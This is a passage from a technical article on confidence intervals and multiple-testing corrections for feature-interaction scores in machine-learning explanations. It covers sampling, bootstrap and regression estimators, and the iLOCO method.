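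$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sqrt{\sum_g\frac{\hat\sigma_g^2}{K_g}}.$$

Only variation within groups contributes to this error, and coalitions of the same size that contain the same members of the pair tend to have similar values. In one test, Kolpaczki and colleagues divided an image into 16 patches and evaluated 5,000 of the 65,536 coalitions. The resulting scores were hard to tell apart from the exact ones by eye, while permutation sampling with the same number of evaluations produced visible errors.

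The standard error requires at least two draws in every group, which small samples don't provide. The algorithm starts every group average at zero, so an empty group stays at zero and biases the score. The proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes a warm-up stage that draws one coalition for every group of every pair. With 30 features, this stage would take about 47,000 evaluations before the main sampling began, and the practical algorithm omits it. Software that reports an interval for stratified scores should therefore also report how many groups were empty or had a single draw.

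### Regression estimators

SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ build a score from averages of sampled values. A regression estimator instead fits a simple function to those values and takes the scores from its coefficients. This works for single features because their Shapley values are the coefficients of the additive function that best fits $v$ across all coalitions, with weights that depend on coalition size. The popular KernelSHAP method fits that function to a sample of coalitions.

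Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, extend the method to the Shapley interaction index. They prove that the regression gives the exact index for pairs if it includes every coalition. For higher orders, they offer a conjecture that they checked numerically. They also propose a second variant, which they call inconsistent because it doesn't converge to the index however many coalitions the analyst evaluates.

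Regression can be much more accurate than averaging. If $v$ is a sum of single-feature and pair terms, a regression on those terms recovers all of them exactly from enough coalitions, while SHAP-IQ's estimates still vary from sample to sample. The regression needs at least as many coalitions as coefficients, which is 465 for 30 features and their pairs, and 4,525 with triples. When Fumagalli and colleagues compared SHAP-IQ with a regression estimator for Faith-Shap, the regression was more accurate on a language model with 14 words as features, but SHAP-IQ was more accurate on 30-feature synthetic functions, many of which contained high-order terms.

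The standard error of a coefficient fitted by regression is harder to compute, because the coefficient is not an average of independent terms. The sampled coalitions determine both the values being fitted and how the regression combines them. The formula $\hat\sigma/\sqrt K$ therefore doesn't apply, and the estimate can be biased unless every coalition is sampled.

### Tree proxies and their bias

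Thies and colleagues propose ProxySHAP, which estimates interaction scores using a proxy, or model, of the value function $v$. It samples coalitions, evaluates $v$ on them, and trains boosted trees to predict $v$ from a list of ones and zeros that shows which features are present. It then computes the trees' interaction scores exactly and quickly. Across 54 datasets, it was usually more accurate than the earlier methods, although KernelSHAP-IQ was better for pairs on some datasets with about 30 features and a large budget.

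The proxy's scores are exact for the proxy but can differ from the target, the scores of $v$. This difference, the *proxy bias*, tends to hide weak interactions. A tree can give two features a nonzero score only if both appear on the same path from root to leaf. If no tree has such a path, the pair's score is exactly zero, even if the true score is 0.05. A zero may only mean that the trees or the sample were too small to pick up the interaction.

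ProxySPEX, a related method, can lose more. It converts the trees into Fourier coefficients (another way of writing a function of present and absent features), keeps the smallest set that accounts for 95% of their total squared size, and refits the coefficients in that set. On one dataset with 85 features, a 99.9% threshold still discarded more than 48% of the coefficients.

ProxySHAP can optionally correct for the proxy's error. Scores are additive, so the score of $v$ equals the score of the proxy $\hat v$ plus the score of the residual $v-\hat v$. The correction estimates the residual's score with the same reweighting as SHAP-IQ and adds it to the proxy's score. The variance bound then depends on the size of the residual instead of the size of $v$. If the proxy's largest error is a tenth of the largest value of $v$, the bound is 100 times smaller.

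The correction removes bias but adds noise, and for higher orders the added noise can be larger than the bias removed. As a rule of thumb, Thies and colleagues recommend using it when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than $n^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the highest order. They tested it on 32 tabular datasets, with 30 inputs from each. For pairs, it improved accuracy on datasets with up to 90 features if the budget was large enough. For triples, it reduced accuracy on datasets with more than 30 features, even at large budgets.

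"Much larger" can mean a very wide margin in this rule. With 60 features, $n^{k-1}$ is only 60 for pairs, but in the experiments the correction helped on medium-sized problems only above 10,000 coalitions. The rule is also about average accuracy, so an analyst can't use it to judge whether an interval is valid. A proxy without the correction may have a smaller typical error and still have no usable standard error.

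By default, ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to train the proxy and to estimate the residual's score. A model's errors are usually smaller on the coalitions it was trained on, so a standard error computed from those residuals will tend to be too small, making the interval too narrow. Thies and colleagues note that their variance bound doesn't strictly apply in this case.

An analyst who needs an interval can train the proxy on one set of coalitions and estimate the residual's score on another. The proxy is then fixed before the second sample, so the corrected score is unbiased, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the residual terms divided by the square root of their number. Thies and colleagues found such a split less accurate than reusing the coalitions, so the analyst gives up some accuracy to get a valid interval. The average of a pair's residual terms in the second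 sample also estimates the proxy's bias for that pair.

### Bootstrapping the coalitions

The bootstrap is a general way to estimate a standard error when there is no formula for it. The analyst draws $K$ coalitions with replacement from the $K$ already sampled, recomputes the scores, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and takes each score's standard deviation across the repeats. This needs no new model evaluations. For SHAP-IQ, the bootstrap gives nearly the same answer as $\hat\sigma/\sqrt K$, so it is mainly useful for regression estimators and proxies.

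The resampling has to follow the original sampling scheme:

- Coalitions that the software evaluated because it covers their whole size, such as the 62 smallest and largest, stay in every resample. They were never random.
- Some software draws each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. The two are not independent, so the analyst should resample them as a unit. The formula for the standard error needs the same change, with the average of each couple as one term.
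- If the sampler never draws the same coalition twice, a standard error that assumes independent draws is slightly too large, which is the safer direction.

The bootstrap measures how much the estimates vary around their own average, not how far that average is from the exact score. If a pair's exact score is 0.05 but the trees miss the interaction in every resample, all 1,000 estimates are zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

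When Fumagalli and colleagues ran SHAP-IQ on only the smallest and largest coalitions and skipped the random sampling, the combined scores up to order four were more accurate than with sampling. This version of the estimator gives the same answer every time, so resampling would show no error, even though the scores were not exact.

Each proxy retrained on a resample also has less to learn from than the original, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct coalitions. Splitting a budget of 20,000 coalitions into ten separate runs of 2,000 avoids duplicates, but the results then describe a proxy trained on 2,000 coalitions, which is probably more biased than one trained on all 20,000. Reliable checks for bias use information from outside the sample, either residuals on fresh coalitions or exact scores for a similar problem with few enough features to evaluate in full. Muschalik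 and colleagues precomputed exact scores for more than 2,000 problems in *shapiq* for this purpose.

### Exact scores for tree models

If the model itself consists of decision trees, the analyst can avoid subset-sampling error altogether. Take one tree and one background row. The model's output then depends only on which features are present, and each leaf has a set $R$ of features that must be present to reach it and a set $L$ that must be absent. A leaf adds to the score of $S$ only if $R$ and $L$ together contain all of $S$. In that case, with $c$ as the leaf's value, it adds

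$$c\cdot\frac{(-1)^{u}}{(a+b+1)\binom{a+b}{a}},$$

where $u$ is the number of features of $S$ in $L$, and $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of features in $R$ and $L$ that are not in $S$.

The three-feature example is such a tree. One leaf, with value 3, requires features 1 and 2 present and feature 3 absent. Another, with value 5, requires all three. For the pair (1,2), both fractions are 1/2, so the score is 3/2 + 5/2 = 4, as before. The computer visits each leaf once and never lists the coalitions, so the calculation is fast even for trees with hundreds of features. For a model with many trees, it adds their scores.

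Two exact algorithms can still disagree if they remove features differently, because each computes exact scores for a different value function. The formula above takes the missing values from background rows. TreeSHAP-IQ, the tree algorithm in *shapiq*, instead follows both branches at a split on a missing feature and weights them by how many training rows went each way.

With background rows, the score is exact only for the rows the analyst chose. If the target is an average over the whole population of such rows, sampling them adds a separate error. This error is easy to measure because the score is the average of the scores computed with each row separately. Thies and colleagues used 50 rows, so a standard deviation of 0.2 between those scores would give a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{50}=0.028$.

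## Error from the data and from training

Even if an analyst evaluates every coalition exactly, the interaction score still depends on the rows used to train the model, the rows explained, and the random seed used in training. The bootstrap can measure all three kinds of variation, but each needs its own version.

| What changes in each repeat | What stays fixed | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The explained rows | The model | One model, average over inputs |
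| The training rows, with a refit each time | The training procedure | The learner |
| The random seed, with a refit each time | The training rows | The average over seeds for this one dataset |

The fixed-model version takes little computation because it requires no retraining. If the score is an average over rows, the bootstrap gives nearly the same standard error as the ordinary formula. For example, if a pair's interaction has a standard deviation of 0.5 across rows, 10,000 rows give a standard error of 0.005. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of classifiers for eye-movement data, warns that fixed-model intervals are too narrow wherever refitting changes the results.

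In the refit version, the analyst draws a new training set with replacement from the original one, trains a new model and recomputes the score. The standard deviation of the scores across refits is the standard error. The analyst should not divide it by the square root of the number of refits, because the published score comes from one model. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the 95% interval is about six times as wide as the fixed-model interval in the example above, and explaining more rows will not narrow it.

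*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) compares the two kinds of interval for a model that predicts students' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades. Most of the uncertainty came from the model rather than from the rows used to explain it. The wider interval covers the true relationship only if the learner is unbiased, an assumption that can't be confirmed from the data. A learner is unbiased if its models, averaged over training sets, equal the best possible model.

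Changing only the seed measures how much a score depends on chance events in training, such as the starting weights of a neural network, but not how much it would change with a different dataset. Ordinary linear regression uses no seed, so an interval computed this way would have zero width even if the model were trained on only 20 rows.

Each bootstrap repeat also has to compute the score the same way as the published one. According to *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, if the published score is an average over $R$ random replicates but each bootstrap repeat uses only one, the bootstrap variance is too large by $v(1-1/R)$, where $v$ is the variance a single replicate contributes. A larger variance estimate doesn't guarantee a valid interval, because it doesn't correct for bias or a poor normal approximation.

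If each refit's score comes from a sample of coalitions, the spread across refits also includes the subset-sampling error. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018) treat a similar problem for single inputs in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*. They replace a slow simulation with a fast statistical approximation, and their intervals combine the sampling error with the error of that approximation.

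### Three ways the bootstrap goes wrong

**Duplicated rows.** A bootstrap resample contains several copies of some rows and none of others. If the analyst resamples before splitting the data into 80% training and 20% validation rows, about 55% of the validation rows have an identical copy in the training set. The validation error is then too low, and any decision based on it, such as when to stop training, favours overfitted models. Scores based on prediction error are also biased. *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator* (2022) demonstrates the underlying bias in a simulation where importance calculated from an overfitted model's training rows is wrong, especially for irrelevant features. The analyst can avoid duplicates across the two sets by splitting the data first and resampling within each part, or by validating each refit on the roughly 37% of rows missing from its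 resample.

**Overlapping training sets.** Many analysts avoid duplicates by training each refit on a random 80% of the rows, without replacement, and averaging the scores. Any two of these training sets share about 80% of their rows, so the scores are correlated. The usual standard error, $s/\sqrt k$ for $k$ refits with standard deviation $s$, treats them as independent. It shrinks towards zero as the computer runs more refits, although the dataset hasn't grown. A correction by Nadeau and Bengio adds a term that doesn't shrink:

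$$\text{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac1k+\frac{m_{\text{test}}}{m_{\text{train}}}},$$

where $m_{\text{test}}$ and $m_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of test and training rows in each split.

Suppose 15 refits give an average interaction of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The uncorrected 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.15. With an 80/20 split, the correction makes the standard error 2.2 times as large, and the interval becomes −0.01 to 0.21. (Both intervals use the t-distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, as *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* recommends.)

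*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* notes that the correction rests on strong assumptions that often fail but still improves the variance estimate. Burk and colleagues recommend about 15 refits and describe the resulting coverage as improved but still imperfect. Researchers have tested the correction mainly on permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature increases a model's error. Burk and colleagues call its use with other methods experimental, and that would include interaction scores.

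**Averages of absolute scores.** Software often summarises a pair by the average absolute value of its interaction over many rows. If the row scores contain noise, this average can't reach zero. Pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an average absolute value of $0.1\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.08. With 1,000 rows, the bootstrap interval would run from about 0.076 to 0.084, although the true interaction is zero on every row. Adding rows only narrows the interval around the same wrong value.

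The same noise raises the scores of weak interactions more than those of strong ones. A true interaction of 0.1 on every row gets an average absolute score of 0.117, while one of 0.3 stays at 0.300. Refitting on resamples increases this bias, because each refit adds new noise to the noise already in the data. If the new noise is as large as the original noise, a pair with no interaction scores about 0.08 in the original analysis and 0.11 in a typical refit, so the bootstrap interval may not contain the published estimate.

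If the interaction has the same direction on most rows, the signed average avoids the upward bias. Otherwise, the analyst can train two models on separate data, multiply their scores on each row, and average the products. The two models' errors are independent, so they cancel on average, and the result estimates the mean squared interaction without the bias. This estimate can be negative, so its confidence interval can include zero.

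### A standard error from a formula

The bootstrap is slow when each repeat requires fitting a new model, or one for every coalition. A formula can replace it for some value functions. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, derive one for $R^2$, the share of the variation in an outcome that a linear regression explains. Here $v(A)$ is the $R^2$ of a regression on only the features in $A$.

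Their derivation has four steps:

1. In a large sample, the errors in the correlations between all the variables are jointly normal, with covariances that have a known formula.
2. Determinants of correlation matrices are smooth functions of those correlations, so their errors are jointly normal too.
3. Each coalition's $R^2$ is one minus a ratio of two such determinants.
4. Each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the $R^2$ values.

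Steps 2 to 4 use the *delta method*. Near the true value, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so a small normal error in its input becomes a normal error in its output, multiplied by the slope.

Only step 4 involves the Shapley value, and an interaction index is also a weighted sum of coalition values, $I(S)=\sum_A \gamma_S(A)\,v(A)$. The same argument therefore works for interactions if we replace the Shapley weights with the multipliers $\gamma_S(A)$ from the previous section. Let $m$ be the number of rows and $\Sigma_{AB}/m$ the covariance of the estimates $\hat v(A)$ and $\hat v(B)$. Then, in large samples,

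$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat I(S)\big)\approx\frac1m\sum_{A}\sum_{B}\gamma_S(A)\,\gamma_S(B)\,\Sigma_{AB}.$$

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. To compare the scores of two interactions $S$ and $S'$, the analyst needs their covariance, which is obtained by replacing $\gamma_S(B)$ with $\gamma_{S'}(B)$.

With two features, the interaction is $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$, since an empty regression explains nothing. Its variance is

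$$\frac1m\big(\Sigma_{12,12}+\Sigma_{1,1}+\Sigma_{2,2}-2\Sigma_{12,1}-2\Sigma_{12,2}+2\Sigma_{1,2}\big).$$

The covariances matter because all three $R^2$ values come from the same rows and tend to rise and fall together.

The analyst can find the standard error of an interaction score without computing every covariance between the coalition estimates. With ten features, there are 1,024 coalitions and about 525,000 distinct covariances. In a large sample, the error in each $\hat v(A)$ is approximately an average of one contribution per row. Multiplying a row's contributions by $\gamma_S(A)$ and summing over coalitions gives that row's contribution to the error in the interaction score. The standard error is the standard deviation of these sums, divided by $\sqrt m$. The analyst still has to estimate all $2^n$ coalition values.

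Fryer and colleagues found their intervals much faster to compute than bootstrap intervals, and in some cases more accurate. They assume the variables have a roughly elliptical joint distribution, such as a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the formula needs many more quantities from the data: 330 fourth-order moments for 10 features and 31,465 for 30.

An interaction in $R^2$ also differs from an interaction in a model's predictions. A linear regression without product terms has no interactions in its predictions, but two correlated features can still have a nonzero interaction in $R^2$, because they explain some of the same variation.

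### Why the normal limit can fail at zero

Suppose two uncorrelated features have correlations $a$ and $b$ with the outcome, and all variables are normal. The two features together explain exactly the sum of what they explain separately, so the true interaction in $R^2$ is zero. In a sample, the features will have some small correlation $r_{12}$ by chance, and the estimated interaction is approximately $-2ab\,r_{12}$. The standard error of $r_{12}$ is $1/\sqrt m$, so the standard error of the interaction is

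$$\frac{2|ab|}{\sqrt m}.$$

With $a=b=0.5$ and 1,000 rows, this is 0.016. The normal interval works well here, although the true interaction is zero.

But if the second feature is irrelevant, $b$ is zero and so is the standard error in the formula. The estimate still varies, because the sample value of $b$ isn't exactly zero. Its error is a product of two small random errors, which shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$ and doesn't follow a bell curve. The usual 95% interval, with its standard error estimated from the sample, then misses zero less than once in 2,000 studies. This case is common in a search through many candidates, because most pairs may contain an irrelevant feature.

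The interval can also fail in the other direction, by excluding a true value of zero. According to Fryer and colleagues, the variance of $R^2$ itself is $4\kappa\rho^2(1-\rho^2)^2/m$, where $\rho^2$ is the true value and $\kappa$ is 1 for normal data. The variance is zero when the features explain nothing. But with 20 irrelevant features and 1,000 rows, the estimated $R^2$ is about 0.02, and using that estimate in the formula gives a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.037. In large samples, such intervals exclude zero about three times in four.

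*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a bootstrap to build confidence sets for Shapley values. The bootstrap resamples the rows' contributions to the coalition values and combines them with the Shapley weights. Later work cites the paper for tests of zero importance.

### Debiased intervals for SHAP importance

The $R^2$ formula works because linear regression estimates only a few correlations. A flexible learner has to estimate a whole function, and its error shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt m$. If that error carries over directly to the score, an interval of the usual width is centred on the wrong value.

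In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) solve this problem for the importance of single features. They estimate a feature's average squared or absolute SHAP value in the data-generating process, calculated from the true average outcome for each input instead of a model's predictions. They first estimate the feature's SHAP value for each input, $\hat\phi(x)$, then add corrections that cancel most of the effect of errors in $\hat\phi$.

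For the squared value, suppose that $\hat\phi=\phi+\delta$, where $\phi$ is the true SHAP value and $\delta$ is the error. The simple estimate is

$$\hat\phi^2=\phi^2+2\phi\delta+\delta^2.$$

The simple estimate $\hat\phi^2$, where $\hat\phi=\phi+\delta$, includes the error term $2\phi\delta$, which is proportional to $\delta$. The first correction adds $2\hat\phi(\phi-\hat\phi)$. The true $\phi$ is unknown, but the correction only needs an average, so the method can substitute a SHAP calculation that uses the fitted model and a randomly chosen background row. If the fitted model is accurate, the corrected estimate is $\phi^2-\delta^2$. With $\phi=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the simple estimate is 1.21 and the corrected one is 0.99. A second correction uses the model's prediction errors to correct for mistakes in the model in the same way.

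The corrected estimate is approximately normal if the error in $\hat\phi$ shrinks faster than $m^{-1/4}$, which many flexible learners can achieve, and if the other fitted quantities are accurate enough. The analyst has to fit all of them on separate rows. SHAP combines some feature values from one row with the rest from another, and the theory doesn't apply if some of these combinations never occur in the data.

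The average absolute value needs another step because $|x|$ has a corner at zero, where its slope is undefined. Whitehouse and colleagues replace it with the smooth function $|x|\tanh(\beta|x|)$. With $\beta=100$, a value of 0.05 stays almost unchanged, while 0.001 falls to 0.0001. They let $\beta$ grow with the sample size at a rate that makes the smoothing bias disappear without making the function too sharp.

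For an irrelevant feature, the variance formula again gives zero. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest choosing a minimum variance in advance and using it whenever the estimate is smaller. The interval is then valid, though sometimes wider than necessary. (Their printed formula takes the smaller of the two variances, but the method needs the larger.)

Whitehouse and colleagues do not extend the method to interactions. Extending it to squared interaction scores seems feasible, because the interaction of a pair on one input is also a weighted sum of average outcomes at mixed inputs. The weights in both corrections would change, and someone would have to prove that the errors still cancel. Until then, the published interval shouldn't be used for an average absolute interaction score.

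If a regression with explicit product terms is good enough, a Bayesian model can provide intervals for its interactions directly. Van de Wiel, Amestoy and Hoogland (2023) describe such a model in *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models*. It shrinks every coefficient towards zero, and shrinks an interaction more when its two features have weak effects of their own. They tested the model on a health study of 21,570 people, with 14 features and 85 interaction terms. They fitted it to samples of 1,000 and treated estimates from the full dataset as the truth. At equal rates of false positives, its intervals for effects on cholesterol detected more of the true effects than ordinary regression p-values did. The intervals depend on the assumed form of the regression and on the link between interactions and individual effects.

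### iLOCO: four models and one interval

*iLOCO* takes a different approach. It accepts whatever models the learner produces and measures how well they predict. Let $e$ be the expected error on new data of a model trained with all the features, and $e_{-j}$, $e_{-k}$ and $e_{-jk}$ the errors after retraining without feature $j$, without $k$, and without both. The score is the increase in error from losing $j$, plus the increase from losing $k$, less the increase from losing both:

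$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk}=(e_{-j}-e)+(e_{-k}-e)-(e_{-jk}-e)=e_{-j}+e_{-k}-e_{-jk}-e.$$

Suppose the full model has an error of 1.0, where feature $j$ alone reduces the error by 0.3, $k$ alone by 0.2, and their interaction by another 0.4. A model without $j$ also loses the interaction, so its error is 1.7. Without $k$ the error is 1.6, and without both it is 1.9. The score is 1.7 + 1.6 − 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.4, because removing the features separately counts the interaction twice, while removing them together counts it once.

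This score is a discrete derivative. Let the value function be minus the error, $v(A)=-e(A)$, where $e(A)$ is the error of a model trained on the features in $A$, and let $T$ contain every feature except $j$ and $k$. Then

$$\Delta_{jk}v(T)=-e+e_{-k}+e_{-j}-e_{-jk}=\text{iLOCO}_{jk}.$$

iLOCO is the discrete derivative at the largest coalition, which is one term of the Shapley interaction index for this value function. The index gives that term a weight of $1/(n-1)$, or 1/8 for the nine insurance factors. iLOCO leaves out the other coalitions, so it doesn't need a model for each of them. However, it can't detect an interaction that appears only when some other feature is missing.

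The discrete derivative at the largest coalition includes higher-order terms in full. In the three-feature example from the first section, the pair (1,3) has no pairwise term and a Shapley interaction index of 1, but its discrete derivative at the largest coalition is 2, the full value of the three-way term. A proposition in *iLOCO* equates the score with the pairwise term alone, which is correct only when no higher-order term contains the pair. In her slides *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025), Genevera Allen, one of the method's developers, more accurately describes the score as including all terms that contain the pair.

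Correlated features can push the score below zero. If two features carry almost the same information, removing either one does little harm but removing both does a lot, so the score is strongly negative. *iLOCO* presents this as a way to find important correlated features that single-feature scores miss. Correlation can also hide a real interaction. If the interaction contributes +0.4 and the shared information contributes −0.4, the score is zero, so an interval around zero doesn't rule out an interaction.

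The general formula that *iLOCO* gives for larger feature sets reverses the sign for pairs and other even orders, so an analyst who codes it for pairs would get negative scores for interactions.

### The split and minipatch versions

In the split version, the analyst trains the four models on one part of the data, then calculates $e_{-j}+e_{-k}-e_{-jk}-e$ for each row of the other part from the prediction errors on that row. The score is the average of these row scores, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of test rows. Scoring every pair requires one full model, one model for each feature left out and one for each pair left out, which makes 56 models for 10 features and 125,251 for 500.

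The minipatch version, iLOCO-MP, instead trains many small models, each on random subsets of the rows and features. The final model averages their predictions. To predict a row as if it had been absent from training, the software averages the predictions of only the small models trained without that row. To remove a pair of features as well, it uses only those trained without the row or either feature. If there are 10 features and each small model uses two of them and 20% of the rows, about half qualify for any given row and pair. The software therefore gets all four predictions for each row without further training, and computes the average and standard error from all the rows.

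Unlike the split interval, the minipatch interval applies to a model trained on all the data. Both treat the training data as fixed, so neither measures how much the score would vary if someone collected new data and retrained the model.

The minipatch interval also applies only to a minipatch model, which may differ greatly from the one the analyst wants to explain. With 10 features and two per small model, a given pair appears in only 1 of every 45 small models. If the features are independent, the averaged model shrinks the pair's interaction to about 1/45 of its true size and each feature's own effect to about a fifth. It can't represent three-way interactions.

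In *LOCO-AdaMP*, Cheng and Zheng (2026) address part of this weakness. When only a few features matter, many small models contain none of them and predict badly. Their method samples features in rounds and is more likely to select those that looked important in the previous round. In simulations with 200 rows, it predicted much better than uniform sampling, especially with 500 features. They prove that the intervals remain valid in large samples, but only for the importance of single features.

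### What the intervals assume

Both versions of iLOCO require independent rows from the same population, and no small group of rows may dominate the average. Beyond that, the split version needs only enough test rows for the central limit theorem. The minipatch version has a harder problem, because every row helps to train the models that score other rows. Its proof limits how much one row can matter:

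- A small change in a prediction can cause only a proportionally small change in the error. Absolute error meets this condition, but squared error does so only if outcomes and predictions are bounded.
- The predictions of any two small models differ by no more than a fixed amount.
- The number of rows in each small model grows more slowly than the square root of the total number of rows.
- The number of small models grows faster than $m\log m$, where $m$ is the number of rows.

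The simulations in *iLOCO* trained each small model on 20% of the rows, which doesn't meet the third condition as the dataset grows. With 500 rows, 20% is 100, while the square root of 500 is about 22. The simulations therefore test the method outside the conditions of its proof.

The last two conditions also become stricter as the variance of a pair's row scores falls, and they are impossible to meet at zero variance. The same problem occurs with $R^2$. If two independent features have additive effects, the row scores still vary under squared error because each contains a product of the two effects. If one feature is irrelevant, that product disappears and only training noise remains. Allen's slides mention a minimum variance as a solution for single-feature scores, but the published iLOCO intervals don't include one.

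### Coverage and run times

To check the intervals, *iLOCO* simulated datasets with 10 independent features and computed 90% intervals for a pair without an interaction. It used three learners (a kernel method, a neural network and a random forest) and approximated the exact target with 10,000 new rows and 10,000 small models. The minipatch intervals contained the target slightly more than 90% of the time, and the split intervals reached 90% coverage once the sample was large enough. Results were similar for a pair with a real interaction.

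Each coverage figure comes from only 50 simulated datasets. If the true coverage is 90%, the observed figure has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so anything from 82% to 98% would be unsurprising. That is precise enough to rule out intervals that fail badly, but not to distinguish 90% coverage from 85%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 datasets. The test also used a feature pair chosen in advance, and intervals for the top-ranked pairs need a further adjustment.

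In another test, *iLOCO* simulated a three-way interaction between features 1, 2 and 3 and counted how often the pair (1,2) ranked first among all 45 pairs. The three-way term contributes equally to the pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3), so each should rank first in about a third of the runs. The split version put (1,2) first in about a quarter of them, but *iLOCO* counts these as errors and suggests they come from instability caused by splitting a small dataset. The minipatch version almost never put the pair first, as expected if each small model saw only two features and couldn't learn the three-way term. A later benchmark, covered in the section on replication, also found false positives with iLOCO.

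The minipatch version's main advantage is speed. These are the times in seconds for scoring all the pairs in a dataset:

| Method | 250 rows, 10 features | 500 rows, 20 features | 1,000 rows, 100 features | 10,000 rows, 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman's H-squared | 285 | 97,201 | over 6 days | over 6 days |
| Faith-Shap | 70 | 72,801 | over 6 days | over 6 days |
| Iterative random forest | 14 | 18 | 20 | 77 |
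| iLOCO, split | 17 | 145 | 738 | 5,481 |
| iLOCO, minipatch | 24 | 27 | 39 | 194 |

Both iLOCO versions ran on 11 processes at once and the other methods did not, which accounts for part of the difference in running time. The iterative random forest was faster on every dataset but works only with random forests. The comparison also leaves out faster estimators of Shapley interactions, such as SVARM-IQ and ProxySHAP.

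An interaction score can have a valid interval even when the pair of features isn't meaningful. *iLOCO* applied the minipatch version to data on 1,728 cars, with features such as price, safety and number of doors each split into several yes-or-no columns. One of the strongest interactions was between "4 doors" and "5 or more doors". No car can have both, so the score can't describe their joint effect and must come from the way the columns code a single feature.

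## Counting the candidates and correcting p-values

An interval that is valid for one pair chosen in advance may not be valid for pairs at the top of a ranked list, because the analyst searched for those pairs. Correcting for that search starts with the *candidate family*, meaning all the interactions the analyst could have reported, including those left out. With $n$ features there are $\binom{n}{s}$ candidates of order $s$.

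| Features | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 84 | 126 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 230,300 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 41 billion |

The last row could be a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. If no pair interacts and the analyst tests every pair at the 0.05 level, they will get about 61 false findings on average for the 50 features and about 25,000 for the 1,000 tokens.

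The family can be larger than the number of pairs. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, so an analyst who tries 12 combinations of index, removal method and output scale and reports the strongest result overall has 14,700 candidates.

How the analyst groups the tests can also change the result. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) re-examine a study of children with low-level lead exposure, which compared 35 ratings and test scores in three groups. Controlling the family-wise error rate within each group gives six significant effects, but controlling it over all 35 gives only two. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) gives nine either way. They add that FDR control within separate groups also holds for the combined list if the groups are large and each contains at least one real effect. An analyst who tests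 pairs and triples of features separately can't assume this, because there may be no real three-way interactions.

### Three corrections on ten p-values

Let $m$ be the number of candidates and $\alpha$ the error rate the analyst will accept.

- *Bonferroni* keeps every interaction with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$. This limits the family-wise error rate to $\alpha$.
- *Benjamini–Hochberg* (BH) sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with $i\alpha/m$. It finds the largest rank that meets its threshold and keeps everything up to that rank. This limits the FDR to $\alpha$, under conditions given below.
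- *Benjamini–Yekutieli* (BY) does the same with $\alpha/c_m$ in place of $\alpha$, where $c_m=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m$. This limits the FDR to $\alpha$ under any dependence between the tests.

Five features form ten pairs. Suppose the pairs have the p-values in the table and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.005 at every rank, and $c_{10}$ is 2.93.

| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | BY threshold | Kept by |
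|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | All three |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.010 | 0.0034 | All three |
| 3 | 0.0045 | 0.015 | 0.0051 | All three |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.020 | 0.0068 | BH, BY |
| 5 | 0.0270 | 0.025 | 0.0085 | BH |
| 6 | 0.0290 | 0.030 | 0.0102 | BH |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.035 | 0.0119 | None |
| 8 | 0.2100 | 0.040 | 0.0137 | None |
| 9 | 0.4600 | 0.045 | 0.0154 | None |
| 10 | 0.7800 | 0.050 | 0.0171 | None |

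Without a correction, seven pairs would pass. Bonferroni keeps three, BY four and BH six. The fifth pair misses its own BH threshold, but BH keeps it because the sixth pair meets the threshold at its rank.

BY can be stricter than Bonferroni. With 1,225 candidates, $c_m$ is 7.69, so BY has the higher threshold only from the eighth rank on. If BY keeps seven pairs or fewer, Bonferroni keeps all of them too, with a stronger guarantee. An analyst who expects only a handful of real interactions may as well use Bonferroni.

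Burk and colleagues suggest FDR control for exploratory work, where a few false entries are tolerable, and family-wise control for confirmatory work.

### Why the tests depend on one another

Interaction tests share features, a model, and usually the explained rows, so one odd group of training rows can shift many scores at once.

Bonferroni remains valid however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false finding can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. BH does need an assumption about how they are related. Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that it controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have a kind of positive dependence. Roughly, this dependence means that a larger test statistic for any true null hypothesis never makes large statistics for the other tests less likely.

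Interaction scores can violate this condition. When all the pair scores come from one sample of coalitions, their errors offset each other (see the section on subset sampling). Training can have a similar effect. If features 1 and 3 are nearly identical, a tree that splits on feature 1 gains little by also splitting on feature 3, so a stronger interaction for (1,2) tends to mean a weaker one for (2,3). Benjamini and Yekutieli also leave open how far their result extends to two-sided tests, which can detect either synergy or redundancy. BH may still work well for interactions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

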